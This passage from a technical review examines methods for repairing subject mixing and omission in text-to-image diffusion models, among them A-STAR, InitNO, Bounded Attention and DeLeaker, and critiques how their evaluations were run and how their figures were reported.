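Agarwal and colleagues designed A-STAR's two losses for the overlapping and fading maps they had observed. The segregation loss is the soft overlap between two subjects' maps, added up over all pairs of subjects. Unlike SynGen's loss, it applies directly to "a cat and a dog". The retention loss compares each subject's map with a box drawn around its bright area at the previous step:

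retention loss for one subject = 1 − (sum over patches of the smaller of map and box) / (sum over patches of both)

The box has a value of 1 inside and 0 outside. If the map for "umbrella" was strong at the top right, the loss helps keep it strong there. The method updates the latent at every step using both losses.

In a survey of 26 people, A-STAR received 94.8 percent of votes for prompts with two animals. Attend-and-Excite received 3.0 percent, though it had won over 90 percent in its own study. Participants had to choose one set of images, so a method with a modest but consistent advantage can win nearly every vote. The two methods were much closer in an automatic comparison between the prompts and captions of the generated images. A-STAR scored 0.82, Attend-and-Excite 0.80, and unmodified Stable Diffusion 0.76. A-STAR's segregation loss alone scored 0.79, and its retention loss alone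 scored 0.78.

The survey had no question about features that moved between subjects. A-STAR's clearest examples show missing subjects being restored, such as a salmon that appeared once its attention map no longer overlapped with the bear's. In some of its images with two animals, one is only partly visible. The losses also cannot specify a relationship between subjects, such as a table standing on a carpet.

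### Changing the values but not the maps

*Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2022) addresses the mixing that CLIP's causal mask allows, such as "yellow" affecting the vector for "bananas" in "a yellow apple and red bananas". Its method, Structured Diffusion Guidance, doesn't use gradients.

The method encodes each noun phrase separately and puts the result back in the phrase's place in the full prompt's sequence. It does this once per phrase, which gives several versions of the prompt, and averages their values:

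output = attention map × (values from the full prompt + values from each phrase's version) / (number of phrases + 1)

The attention map still comes from the original prompt, so the first cross-attention layer sends content to the same places as before. This formula makes only a weak correction. With two phrases, it averages three versions of "bananas", and only one comes from "red bananas" alone. The other two still contain whatever "yellow" the encoder added, so averaging removes only a third of it. The end and padding tokens also keep their original content.

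The improvements are correspondingly small. On prompts with two coloured objects, the share of images showing both in the right colours rose from 19.2 to 22.7 percent. For longer captions, annotators preferred the method's image in 42.2 percent of pairs and Stable Diffusion's in 35.6 percent. Feng and colleagues had first removed the fifth of pairs that looked most alike. In Rassin and colleagues' test on simple prompts, the method misplaced 67.62 percent of modifiers, almost the same share as the unmodified model did. The method adds very little computation, and Yamaki and colleagues still used it as a baseline in 2026.

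### When an update damages the picture

A gradient update can lower the loss while moving the latent out of distribution, so that it no longer resembles the latents the network was trained on. The network may then handle it badly.

Dahary and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of latent adjustment when subjects are similar. A puppy's face resembles a kitten's, so an update can reduce the puppy's attention to "kitten" by degrading its face. As evidence, they show a faceless puppy and a cartoonish hamster and squirrel produced by Layout Guidance. They add that stronger updates can remove a subject altogether. Layout Guidance forces each word into a set region, so these images don't show how often Attend-and-Excite, SynGen or A-STAR would produce the same defects.

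The papers that introduced those methods also report this problem. Chefer and colleagues warn that many updates can make an image incoherent, so they raise their thresholds gradually. SynGen produced more blurred images when it adjusted all 50 steps instead of 25. Guo and colleagues varied the size of Attend-and-Excite's updates and found that small updates did not fix the fault, large ones distorted the image, and the best size varied by seed.

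At moderate strength, the damage isn't always visible. Raters found SynGen's image more appealing for 16 percent of the harder prompts and unmodified Stable Diffusion's for about 7 percent. In the smaller comparison of SynGen's loss functions, however, the unmodified model was rated slightly more appealing, with 28 percent against 22.

Guo and colleagues' method, InitNO, avoids adjusting the latent midway. It changes only the starting noise, because the correct distribution there is known exactly: each number comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The method replaces the noise ε with μ + σε and adjusts μ and σ to strengthen the weakest subject and reduce the overlap between the subjects' self-attention maps. It also adds a penalty for leaving the correct distribution, which for one number is

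½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and it grows as either moves away from those values. InitNO accepts the noise when the self-attention overlap is low enough and every subject's peak is above 0.8 at the first denoising step. Attend-and-Excite doesn't require that level until step 20. If 50 updates don't meet both conditions, InitNO draws new noise and tries again, for up to five rounds. Generation can then proceed normally or with Attend-and-Excite.

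Later papers found limits to this approach. *Noise Diffusion for Enhancing Semantic Faithfulness in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) found that, in one example with a bear, adjusting the noise's mean and variance barely changed the picture's structure. A bad starting point may have no good one nearby, and replacing the noise then works better than adjusting it. *CoCoNO* adds two attention losses to address the mixing that InitNO leaves, such as a dolphin with turtle-like fins and face. Optimising the starting noise can also still distort the output. *InpaintSLat* (2026), which fills in parts of 3D objects, found that its optimised noise drifted away from a Gaussian and distorted the new parts until it added a similar penalty.

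### Blocking attention between subjects

Bounded Attention, Dahary and colleagues' method, separates the subjects by masking. The user supplies a box for each subject. The program adds −∞ to the score wherever a patch in one box would attend to another subject's words or patches. For a kitten and a puppy, the mask allows the following during ordinary denoising:

| Receiving patch | Word "kitten" | Word "puppy" | Kitten's patches | Puppy's patches | Background patches |
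|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitten's box | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| In the puppy's box | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| In the background | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The background can attend to both animals so that it can form their shadows and reflections, and the animals attend to the background so that they fit into the scene. This leaves an indirect route for leakage, because kitten features can enter a background patch in one layer and reach the puppy in the next. Features may also leak through the end token. Dahary and colleagues confine it to the boxes but keep it because the model needs it to draw the subjects. They remove words such as "and", numbers and prepositions after encoding because they found that these also carry features of nearby subjects.

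A mask can't make a puppy form inside its box, so the early steps also adjust the latent. This phase, called bounded guidance, uses one loss per subject:

loss = 1 − (attention inside the box) / (attention inside the box + α × attention outside it)

If a subject has 6 units of attention inside its box and 2 outside, and α is 2, the loss is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The method applies this loss to both cross-attention and self-attention and reduces the sum of the squared losses. Bounded Attention therefore also moves the latent, but with the mask in place. The puppy's attention to "kitten" is already zero, so making the puppy's face less kitten-like wouldn't lower the loss. Dahary and colleagues use the mask to address their own objection, although it doesn't guarantee that the latent stays in distribution.

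The mask stays in place for the whole run because fine detail can still leak in late steps. After the guidance phase, the program replaces the boxes with closer outlines, since the rough boxes could leave visible seams. It finds these outlines by grouping patches with similar self-attention maps and updates them every five steps.

An example with a red lizard and a turtle shows what each part does. Without guidance, a hybrid of the two formed in the background. Without the mask during guidance, the turtle's neck grew out of its leg. Without the mask during denoising, a turtle replaced the lizard. Without the closer outlines, the lizard had shell-like lines on its back.

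### How well Bounded Attention worked

The published paper reports results on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, using an object detector to check the number and position of objects.

| Method | Counting precision | Counting recall | Correct positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Layout Guidance | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| BoxDiff | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| MultiDiffusion | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
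| Bounded Attention | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.43 |

The gain in recall means that fewer requested objects were missing. The gain in positions is less certain, because in the preprint Dahary and colleagues reported a score of 0.36 for Bounded Attention, almost the same as for Layout Guidance. The other methods' scores were the same as in the published version.

These scores don't measure concept mixing because, as the researchers point out, the detector learned from real photographs, which contain no hybrids. So they also ran a user study with five pairs of similar animals. The 32 participants saw six images from Bounded Attention and six from another method, and picked the ones that were realistic, matched the prompt and layout, and had no mixed features. Bounded Attention produced an estimated 85 percent of the chosen images in the comparison with Layout Guidance, 72 percent with BoxDiff and 95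 percent with MultiDiffusion.

This is the most direct evidence here that a repair reduces mixing between similar animals. But the measure is relative, because 72 percent of the chosen images could be a large or small share of all the images generated. The study didn't include Attend-and-Excite, SynGen or A-STAR.

### What the repairs cost

Each gradient update requires extra computation. Rassin and colleagues measured 4 seconds per image with Stable Diffusion, 8.8 with Attend-and-Excite and 9.76 with SynGen. Bounded Attention makes up to five updates per guidance step, for roughly the first 15 of 50 steps, so it may need up to 75 updates, compared with 25 for SynGen. It stops early if the loss becomes low enough.

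Boxes take effort to draw and have to suit the seed. Crowded layouts can fail even when every subject is the right kind of object. In one attempt at five stringed instruments, two guitars appeared as paintings on the wall, and in another, extra instrument parts appeared at the edges of the boxes.

The method probably works less well when subjects touch. The boxes around two hugging animals would overlap, and blocking attention between the animals removes information that Ventura and colleagues consider useful for drawing the hug. Dahary and colleagues do show convincing images of stacked cake layers and of a penguin riding a bear, so the method can handle touching subjects, but they don't report how often it succeeds.

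Separating the maps during training avoids the extra work for each image. *FaR* (Tran, Che et al., 2025) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a few photographs of particular subjects, such as two individual dogs, with a loss that keeps each subject's attention map inside its outline. Generation then takes no longer than usual and needs no boxes, but the model first needs 5,000 training steps.

| Symptom | Method | What it changes | What it needs | Side effects |
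|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subject is missing | Attend-and-Excite | The latent, in the first half of the steps | A list of the subjects | About twice the generation time; incoherent images if the updates are too strong |
| A colour or material is on the wrong object | SynGen | The latent, in the first half of the steps | Modifiers that the parser links to the right nouns | More than twice the generation time; blur if updates continue too long |
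| Two subjects' maps overlap, or one fades | A-STAR | The latent, at every step | A list of the subjects | A gradient update at every step; subjects may be only partly visible |
| Colours are slightly wrong and speed matters | Structured Diffusion Guidance | The values, but not the maps | Noun phrases from a parser | Often little visible change |
| Only some seeds fail | InitNO | The starting noise | A list of the subjects | Up to 250 updates before generation; mixing can remain |
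| Similar subjects share features | Bounded Attention | The attention scores throughout, and the latent in the early steps | A box for each subject and a seed that suits the boxes | Many gradient updates; stray parts in crowded layouts; possible difficulty with touching subjects |

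## Repairing leakage in joint-attention models and judging the result

FLUX computes attention over words and image patches together, so one set of changes to the attention scores can affect both. DeLeaker, which Ventura and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, uses this to separate similar subjects. It works without gradient updates or the bounding boxes that Bounded Attention relies on. Most of the evidence for it comes from images that the researchers selected because the subjects had mixed, so its success rate is hard to interpret.

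### Three changes to the attention scores

DeLeaker first finds where each subject is forming. For "horse", it averages each patch's pre-softmax attention score with the word across the heads, then marks the patches whose average is more than 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. It then averages the resulting masks over successive blocks and steps, fills small holes and removes stray patches.

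FLUX.1-dev has 57 blocks, so a 20-step run makes 1,140 block passes. In the examples that Ventura and colleagues show, the masks for two animals were already clear after 50 passes, before the first step had ended. By pass 660, in the twelfth step, the masks of animals that mixed had begun to blend, so the method has to extract them early. The preprint gives inconsistent end points for averaging the maps, with the end of the eighth step in its table of settings and the end of the third in its text.

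From the second step to the thirteenth, DeLeaker changes the scores of the patches inside each mask. For a horse beside a cow:

- It blocks the horse's patches from attending to the word "cow".
- It blocks the strongest links from the horse's patches to the cow's patches, meaning those more than two standard deviations above the mean for the two animals. Ventura and colleagues assume that these links carry unwanted features, while the weaker ones help the animals interact.
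- It multiplies the horse's scores with the word "horse" by 1.2. A factor of 2 produced visible artifacts.

The earlier example of one patch in the dog's region shows how these changes interact. The patch had scores of 1 for "cat", 2 for "dog", 0 for "and", 2 for another dog patch and 1 for a cat patch.

| Change | "cat" | "dog" | "and" | Dog patch | Cat patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.128 | 0.348 | 0.047 | 0.348 | 0.128 |
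| "cat" blocked | 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 0.147 |
| "dog" score × 1.2 | 0.109 | 0.444 | 0.040 | 0.297 | 0.109 |
| Both | 0 | 0.498 | 0.045 | 0.334 | 0.123 |

Blocking "cat" shifts some of its attention weight to the cat patch. Strengthening "dog" takes weight away from everything else, including the cat patch. In a U-Net, strengthening "dog" couldn't directly reduce the cat patch's weight, because the cat patch belongs to a separate softmax in another layer.

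DeLeaker leaves several routes for leakage open. The word "horse" can still take in features from the cow's patches, the padding tokens can still carry features between the animals, and the single CLIP vector bypasses attention altogether. DeLeaker also doesn't change the encoded prompt, so if T5 has already mixed two words, the phrase replacement that Kaplan and colleagues tested on FLUX is the more direct repair.

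### A slip in the printed formula

The October 2025 preprint of DeLeaker gives these rules as its equation 3, but the indices contradict the text in all three cases.

| What a horse patch attends to | Change described in the text | Change in equation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The word "cow" | Blocked | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The word "horse" | Multiplied by 1.2 | Blocked |
| Cow patches, where the score is above the threshold | Blocked | None |
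| Other horse patches, where the score is above the threshold | None | Blocked |

Code that followed the equation would remove the horse's link to its own name and strengthen its link to the cow's. The appendix repeats the same indices, but this is almost certainly a notation error. The results would make little sense if Ventura and colleagues had run that version, and they describe the intended one on their project page.

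A second problem, which the preprint doesn't discuss, is that multiplying a negative score weakens the link it is meant to strengthen. Multiplying a score of 2 by 1.2 gives 2.4, which multiplies its exponential by 1.49. Multiplying −2 by 1.2 gives −2.4, which lowers the exponential by a third. The masks make this less likely, because they contain only patches that score above average for the word. But the average is taken over all the heads, and the score in any one head may still be negative. Adding a constant to the score would avoid the problem, since adding 0.4 multiplies the exponential by 1.49 whatever the sign. Anyone who reuses the method should check whether the code multiplies the scores or adds to them.

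### A dataset of mixed images

Ventura and colleagues built a dataset called SLIM (Semantic Leakage in Images) to test the method. They use "semantic leakage" to mean visible mixing between similar subjects. Their conference talk slides list four causes: more subjects, closely related categories, shared interactions such as hugging, and a shared visual style. Each of SLIM's five subsets includes at least one of these.

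The researchers had GPT-4o write prompts that pair similar animals, and generated five images per prompt with FLUX.1-dev. A program then outlined each animal and asked Gemini, a vision-language model, whether it had features of the other one. Two of the researchers checked the flagged images by comparing each animal with photographs from the web.

| Subset | Images generated | Flagged by the program | Confirmed by people | Confirmed, as a share of all images |
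|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal pairs | 1,000 | 790 | 328 | 33% |
| Pairs interacting | 1,000 | 888 | 265 | 27% |
| Pairs interacting, in a set style | 1,000 | 828 | 247 | 25% |
| Three animals | 500 | 361 | 116 | 23% |
| Three fruits or vegetables | 500 | 414 | 175 | 35% |

People rejected about two thirds of the images the program had flagged, so an unaided yes-or-no question to a vision-language model is a poor test for mixing. The confirmed images total 1,131 (the preprint gives 1,130), or 28 percent of the 4,000 generated. The preprint reports this average as 23 percent, which can't be right because that is the lowest value in the five rows.

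### How often DeLeaker helped

The main test uses the 840 images with two animals. Each method produced a new version of each image, and a vision-language model compared it with the original and labelled it better, unchanged or worse. LPIPS measures how different two images look, and is 0 for identical ones.

| Method | Better (%) | Unchanged (%) | Worse (%) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Diffusion (boxes) | 21.7 | 5.0 | 73.3 | 0.72 |
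| RPF (boxes) | 29.8 | 16.6 | 53.6 | 0.64 |
| 3DIS (boxes and a depth map) | 37.2 | 7.6 | 55.2 | 0.76 |
| Prompt asking for distinct animals | 35.5 | 35.4 | 29.2 | 0.33 |
| Prompt describing each animal | 46.7 | 25.7 | 27.6 | 0.41 |
| DeLeaker | 55.8 | 25.4 | 18.8 | 0.22 |
| DeLeaker and descriptions | 62.1 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 0.43 |

The closest competing method needs no access to the network. It adds a sentence to the prompt describing each animal's appearance, such as the zebra's dense black and white stripes. Compared with this method, DeLeaker improved about nine more images per hundred, worsened about nine fewer, and kept much more of the original picture.

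The methods that use boxes made more than half of the images worse. RPF gives each box its own prompt and blocks attention between boxes, so it is the closest method to Bounded Attention in this comparison. But a language model generated its boxes without information about the seed, and Dahary and colleagues had already found that such boxes harm results on Stable Diffusion XL. The result is therefore stronger evidence against imposing layouts than against blocking attention.

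DeLeaker improved 42.4 percent of the simple pairs, 62.6 percent of the interacting pairs and 66.4 percent of those in a set style. A higher repair rate may only mean that the faults were easier to repair, so these results don't clearly show that complex prompts cause stronger mixing, although Ventura and colleagues say they do. By their own filtering figures, complex prompts produced mixed images less often than simple pairs did, though the mixing could have been more severe when it occurred.

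The method also works on Sana, where it improved 64.0 percent of 368 mixed images and made 18.7 percent worse. Describing the animals in the prompt worked about as well, improving 64.1 percent and making 15.9 percent worse, but it changed the images far more. Using both improved 78.6 percent. The success of descriptions alone fits Yamaki and colleagues' finding that Sana's encoder makes good use of extra context.

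### Which change did the work

Ventura and colleagues ran each of DeLeaker's three changes alone, and then the full method with one change removed.

| Version | Better (%) | Unchanged (%) | Worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.8 | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Only strengthening each animal's own word | 51.2 | 31.2 | 17.6 |
| Only blocking the other animal's word | 33.7 | 47.6 | 18.7 |
| Only blocking strong links between the animals' patches | 17.9 | 61.9 | 20.2 |
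| Full method without strengthening | 33.0 | 43.9 | 23.1 |
| Full method without blocking words | 50.6 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Full method without blocking patches | 56.4 | 26.7 | 16.9 |

Strengthening alone produces most of the full method's benefit. It yields 90% as many "major" improvements as the full method, compared with 54% for blocking words alone and 26% for blocking patches alone. The 26% figure overstates the benefit of blocking patches because it counts only improvements. When the researchers blocked only patches, slightly more images got worse than got better, as might happen with any small disturbance. Removing patch blocking from the full method did no harm.

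The preprint overstates the role of blocking words. It reports that removing that part causes a 29 percent loss of improvement, but it gets this figure by adding the percentage losses in major and minor improvements. The share of images that improved fell from 55.8 to 50.6 percent without blocking, a relative loss of 9 percent.

The researchers also tried blocking attention between the two animals' words. This lowered the share of improved images to 50.7 percent, so attention between the words seems to have helped more than it hurt in these images. They conclude that the underlying problem is faulty alignment between text and image, and that attention within the text or within the image matters little.

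### Does self-attention need bounding?

For U-Net models, Dahary and colleagues had concluded that attention to the other subject's words and attention to its patches both need blocking. The difference in architecture may explain part of the disagreement. With joint attention, strengthening "dog" also reduces the weight on the cat's patches, as in the worked example, so one change affects attention to both words and patches.

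Sana is a problem for this explanation. It has separate cross-attention layers for the prompt, like a U-Net, and DeLeaker still worked there without blocking any patches. Ventura and colleagues left out the blocking because it gave inconsistent results and sometimes added artifacts. However, Sana isn't a clean comparison, because it uses linear self-attention, which never computes a softmax over pairs of patches.

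A simpler explanation is that DeLeaker barely tests whether leakage passes between patches. Bounded Attention blocks every link between two subjects' patches, while DeLeaker blocks only the few above its threshold. If the scores between the animals followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold would remove about 2 percent of the links and about 16 percent of their weight. The remaining 84 percent could still be enough to give a horse a cow's ears. The ablation therefore shows only that removing the strongest links adds nothing once the words are corrected. A test of whether patches matter in FLUX would block all the links between the two animals, with and without the changes to the words, using masks that follow the seed's own layout.

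Some evidence comes from a different task, making several edits to one image at once. In *Shifting the Breaking Point of Flow Matching for Multi-Instance Editing*, Zaccagnino, Quattrini and colleagues (2026) tested attention masks in FLUX.1 Kontext, a version of FLUX that edits existing images. The user draws a box for each edit and writes an instruction for it. A strict mask lets the patches in a box attend only to each other, to the matching part of the original image and to their own instruction. A relaxed mask restores attention between all image patches. The researchers tried every combination of the two masks in the early, middle and late layers, on 80 photographs with two to seven edits each.

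| Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Match of each region to its instruction | Change to the background (LPIPS) | Edits attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | Strict | 29.14 | 0.108 | 94.27 |
| Relaxed | Strict | Relaxed | 29.26 | 0.091 | 92.19 |
| Strict | Relaxed | Strict | 28.62 | 0.097 | 80.21 |
| Relaxed | Relaxed | Relaxed | 28.54 | 0.103 | 80.21 |

All four schedules with a strict middle scored at least 29.14 for the match, and all four with a relaxed middle scored at most 28.63. Isolating the regions in the middle layers therefore seems to help, and isolating them elsewhere isn't necessary. *Seg4Diff* also found that words had the most effect in the middle layers of Stable Diffusion 3.

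By the printed formula, the masks differ in more than the links between patches. The relaxed mask also stops the patches in a box from attending to their own instruction, which the text's description doesn't mention. If the code follows the formula, losing the instruction could explain the lower scores, so they wouldn't be good evidence that patches need separating in joint-attention models.

### Judging a repair with a vision-language model

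The table of DeLeaker's results depends on an automatic evaluator, which compares the original and the repaired image in three steps:

1. Gemini 1.5 lists the visible differences between the two animals, first from general knowledge and then from reference pictures in which FLUX drew each animal alone. It merges the two lists.
2. For each animal in each image, it assesses how typical the animal looks, given those differences.
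3. It compares the two images, shown in random order, and labels the change as a major or minor improvement, a major or minor deterioration, or no change.

Splitting the task this way moves much of the comparison into text. Vision-language models often miss fine detail when they compare pictures directly, and their judgments can depend on the order of the pictures. The reference pictures also keep the evaluator from penalizing FLUX for the way it usually draws a horse.

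Ventura and colleagues compared the evaluator's labels with human judgments on 60 prompts. Three annotators per image said which version of each animal looked more typical. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even people often disagree about these faults. The rank correlation between the evaluator's labels and the annotators' majority vote was 0.432. The next table compares the two sets of labels for these prompts.

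| Method | Better, evaluator (%) | Better, people (%) | Worse, evaluator (%) | Worse, people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Diffusion | 19.6 | 21.4 | 69.6 | 57.1 |
| RPF | 22.8 | 28.1 | 59.6 | 45.6 |
| 3DIS | 41.4 | 21.7 | 50.0 | 61.7 |
| Prompt describing each animal | 44.8 | 61.3 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| DeLeaker | 60.7 | 67.8 | 23.2 | 6.8 |

The evaluator and the human raters both ranked DeLeaker first and the descriptive prompt second. But the evaluator found nearly twice as many improvements from 3DIS as people did, and it marked 23 percent of DeLeaker's images as worse, while people marked 7 percent. It also called most of DeLeaker's improvements major, while people called most of them minor. A tool like this can rank methods over hundreds of images if the gaps are large, but it is too unreliable to judge leakage in a single image, such as whether a horse still has a cow's ears.

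DeLeaker's lead is also smaller in human ratings. With about 60 images per method, the gap between 67.8 and 61.3 percent is roughly four images and could easily be chance. The difference in images made worse, about 4 against 15, is more convincing, so DeLeaker's main advantage over a careful prompt may be that it makes fewer images worse.

The evaluator is also instructed to prefer an image with both animals, even if one looks odd, over an image with one animal missing. That rule is sensible for choosing a picture, but it means that some "improvements" may be cases where a missing animal was restored, and some "deteriorations" cases where one was lost. For a study of mixing, it is better to record missing subjects separately.

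### Why CLIP scores miss small mixtures

Many papers judge repairs by CLIP similarity between the image and the prompt, but this score can miss leakage. CLIP turns the whole picture into one vector, and it was trained only to match that vector to the right caption better than to other captions. A picture of a horse with a cow's ears in a field beside a cow still matches "a cow and a horse in a farm" better than almost any other caption, because the ears cover a small part of the picture and the prompt calls for cow features anyway.

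Cropping the picture to one animal removes the second difficulty but not the first. Ventura and colleagues cropped each animal from 821 images and measured the crop's CLIP similarity to the animal's own name and to the other animal's name. They also used BLIP, another vision-language model, to check whether the crop showed each animal. None of the scores correlated significantly with the evaluator's labels, and the coefficients lay between −0.027 and 0.027. Those labels match people's judgments only moderately, so the test could have missed a weak correlation with human judgment, but a good measure of mixing should still have shown some correlation with the labels.

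The editing study gives a second reason for caution, because its CLIP scores did not match people's preferences. FLUX.1 Kontext scored higher when it made the edits one after another than when it made them all in one pass, both for the whole picture (25.71 against 24.71) and for the edited regions (28.27 against 27.58). But the 40 people in the user study strongly preferred the single pass. One likely reason is that repeated editing degrades the image and adds stray textures, flaws that barely affect how well it matches a caption.

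CLIP can still detect large errors, such as an apple that has turned into a diamond, and the ALE-Bench scores in *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-Based Image Editing* rely on it for edits of that size. A low LPIPS value shows that a repair changed the picture little, but a repair that did nothing would score a perfect 0.

### Images selected for their faults

Every image in SLIM comes from a prompt and seed that had already produced an image with mixed concepts. Because of regression to the mean, almost any change to such a run can produce a better image by chance. Some of the improvements in the tables may therefore have little to do with the method.

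The filtering figures give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. The 840 pair images were selected from 3,000, a rate of 28 percent. If every prompt had that rate, a new seed would give an unmixed image 72 percent of the time, which is more often than DeLeaker improved one. Prompts surely differ, and the selected images come mostly from the difficult ones, so a new seed would work less often than that. For example, if half of the prompts gave a mixture 50 percent of the time and the other half 6 percent, the overall rate would still be 28 percent, and a new seed would repair about 55 percent of the selected images.

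The counts of missing subjects show the effect. RAG-Diffusion lost an animal in 57 percent of the images that originally had both. Among the 29 images that originally lacked one, it added an animal in 34 percent. The second figure alone would make RAG-Diffusion look like a partial cure, even though it mostly loses animals. Ventura and colleagues observe that repairs correct the number of subjects more often than they make it wrong, and infer that mixing causes the counting errors, but selection alone could produce the same pattern.

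DeLeaker keeps the seed and most of the image, so its output is not a new random sample. The ablation is also somewhat reassuring, because blocking only the strongest links between patches disturbed the same selected images without improving more of them than it worsened. However, it was a milder disturbance than DeLeaker's and left 62 percent of the images unchanged. As with the interventions in *DifFRACT*, a proper control would change the image about as much as the repair does.

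Two more tests would settle most of the doubt. The first is to run unmodified FLUX on the same prompts with several new seeds and score the results with the same evaluator. The second is to try the repair on unselected images. If 280 of 1,000 such images are mixed, and the repair corrects 150 of them but spoils 40 of the 720 good ones, the number of mixed images falls from 280 to 170. Testing only the 280 mixed images would show that 54 percent improved but would miss the 40 new faults.

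Ventura and colleagues show five good images that DeLeaker left almost unchanged. The images pair a dolphin with a butterfly, a zebra with an owl, a lion with a penguin, an elephant with a spider, and a bear with a parrot. The animals in each pair are unlikely to mix, so good images of similar animals, such as a horse and a donkey, would be a more useful check.

### Subjects that never appear

DeLeaker needs a mask for each subject, so it can do little when a subject fails to form. Among images that should have had three animals but lacked at least one, it added an animal in 37 percent, compared with 62 percent for a prompt asking for distinct animals.

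Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) address this failure in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*. Joint attention updates each word's vector with information from the image, so the vector for "book" should reflect whether the image contains a book. To test this, they generated images with FLUX.1-dev from prompts naming two objects and saved the key vectors of the object words. For each attention head, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the key whether the object would appear in the finished image. They used only objects on which two automatic labelling models agreed.

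In the early layers, the classifiers did no better than chance, probably because the word representations did not yet contain much information from the image. In the middle layers, the best head reached 91.0 percent, and 300 of the 1,368 heads exceeded 80 percent. The predictions closely followed the image as it formed. With "a photo of a car and a book", the book began to show in the preview at the fourth step and the car at the fifth, and each word's predicted probability started to rise at the step when its object appeared.

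This makes the keys useful for detecting whether an object is present, but not for predicting early on that it will be missing. In the first steps, the classifiers predicted "absent" for nearly every object, including those that appeared later. They seem to detect the current state of the picture, which gives little indication of why an object is missing.

The repair shifts the key of each object word:

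new key = key + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction from the average key of objects that appeared to the average key of objects that didn't, σ is the typical spread of keys along that direction, and α sets the strength. The shift makes the word's key look more like that of a missing object, which is how keys look at the start of every run, when the model still has to draw the object. Baek and colleagues apply the shift only early in the run and only in the most accurate heads. The table gives scores on prompts adapted from GenEval, where 1 is perfect.

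| Objects in the prompt | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.1-dev, keys shifted | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, keys shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The gains are large, especially for crowded prompts, although FLUX still fails on most prompts with six objects. A direction learned from missing objects also helped models render objects' properties correctly. In FLUX, the shape score rose from 0.50 to 0.58 and the texture score from 0.64 to 0.70, while the colour score hardly changed.

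Baek and colleagues explain the effect as making the model treat the omission as worse than it is. A simpler possible explanation is that the shifted key attracts more attention from patches that don't yet represent a particular object. The reported scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

They also don't show whether the restored objects are free of mixing. GenEval prompts combine everyday objects such as a car and a book, which seldom blend. If the method restores a missing donkey beside a horse, the donkey may have the horse's ears, and an object detector could still count it as present. For a prompt with similar animals, it would make sense to restore the missing animal first and then check the result for mixing.

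### Several edits at once

Editing has its own form of the problem, because each instruction has to reach one region and leave the others alone. On the same 80 photographs, Zaccagnino and colleagues compared their masks with other methods:

| Method | Match of each region to its instruction | Change to the background (LPIPS) | Edits attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext, all edits in one pass | 27.58 | 0.206 | 94.79 |
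| FLUX.1 Kontext, one edit at a time | 28.27 | 0.150 | 94.27 |
| LoMOE (2024) | 29.40 | 0.090 | 98.96 |
| LayerEdit | 29.07 | 0.147 | 100.00 |
| Attention masks | 29.08 | 0.099 | 89.06 |

The masks clearly improve on unmodified FLUX.1 Kontext, but LoMOE, an older method, does slightly better on all three measures. The masked version also has the lowest attempt rate. An edit that the model skips can't alter neighbouring areas, so some of the gain in the background may come from skipped edits. A fairer comparison would use only the edits that every method attempted.

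The masks seem more useful when there are many edits. On infographics with up to 285 pieces of text to translate, the unmodified model attempted 40 percent of the edits and the masked version attempted 53 percent, with fewer wrong characters. After fine-tuning on similar designs, it attempted 81 percent. Masking is easier when replacing text in separate boxes than when editing two animals that touch, because the text regions rarely need to share anything. The method also requires someone to supply the boxes.

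### How often newer models mix subjects

SLIM's 28 percent is a rare measurement of how often mixing occurs, but it applies to FLUX.1-dev, a model from 2024, and to prompts that GPT-4o wrote to provoke mixing. The rate for ordinary prompts is probably much lower. For the prompts tested, 28 percent is more likely too low than too high, because people checked only the images the program had flagged. Ventura and colleagues also keep a separate set of 222 images with the wrong number of subjects, some of which may be fusions.

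Their results for Sana can't be used to calculate a second rate, because they report how many mixed images they kept but not how many they generated. There appear to be no comparable figures for models released in 2026. GenEval scores can't replace them, because they don't measure whether features moved from one subject to another.

Measuring the rate for a new model requires a fixed list of prompts with similar subjects, several seeds for each prompt, and people to check every image against reference pictures, including images that look fine at first. It doesn't require access to the model's internals. With 100 independent images and a true rate near 28 percent, the estimate would be within about 9 percentage points of the true rate 95 percent of the time. Images generated from the same prompt with different seeds tend to succeed or fail together, so many prompts with few seeds each give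 a better estimate than few prompts with many seeds each.
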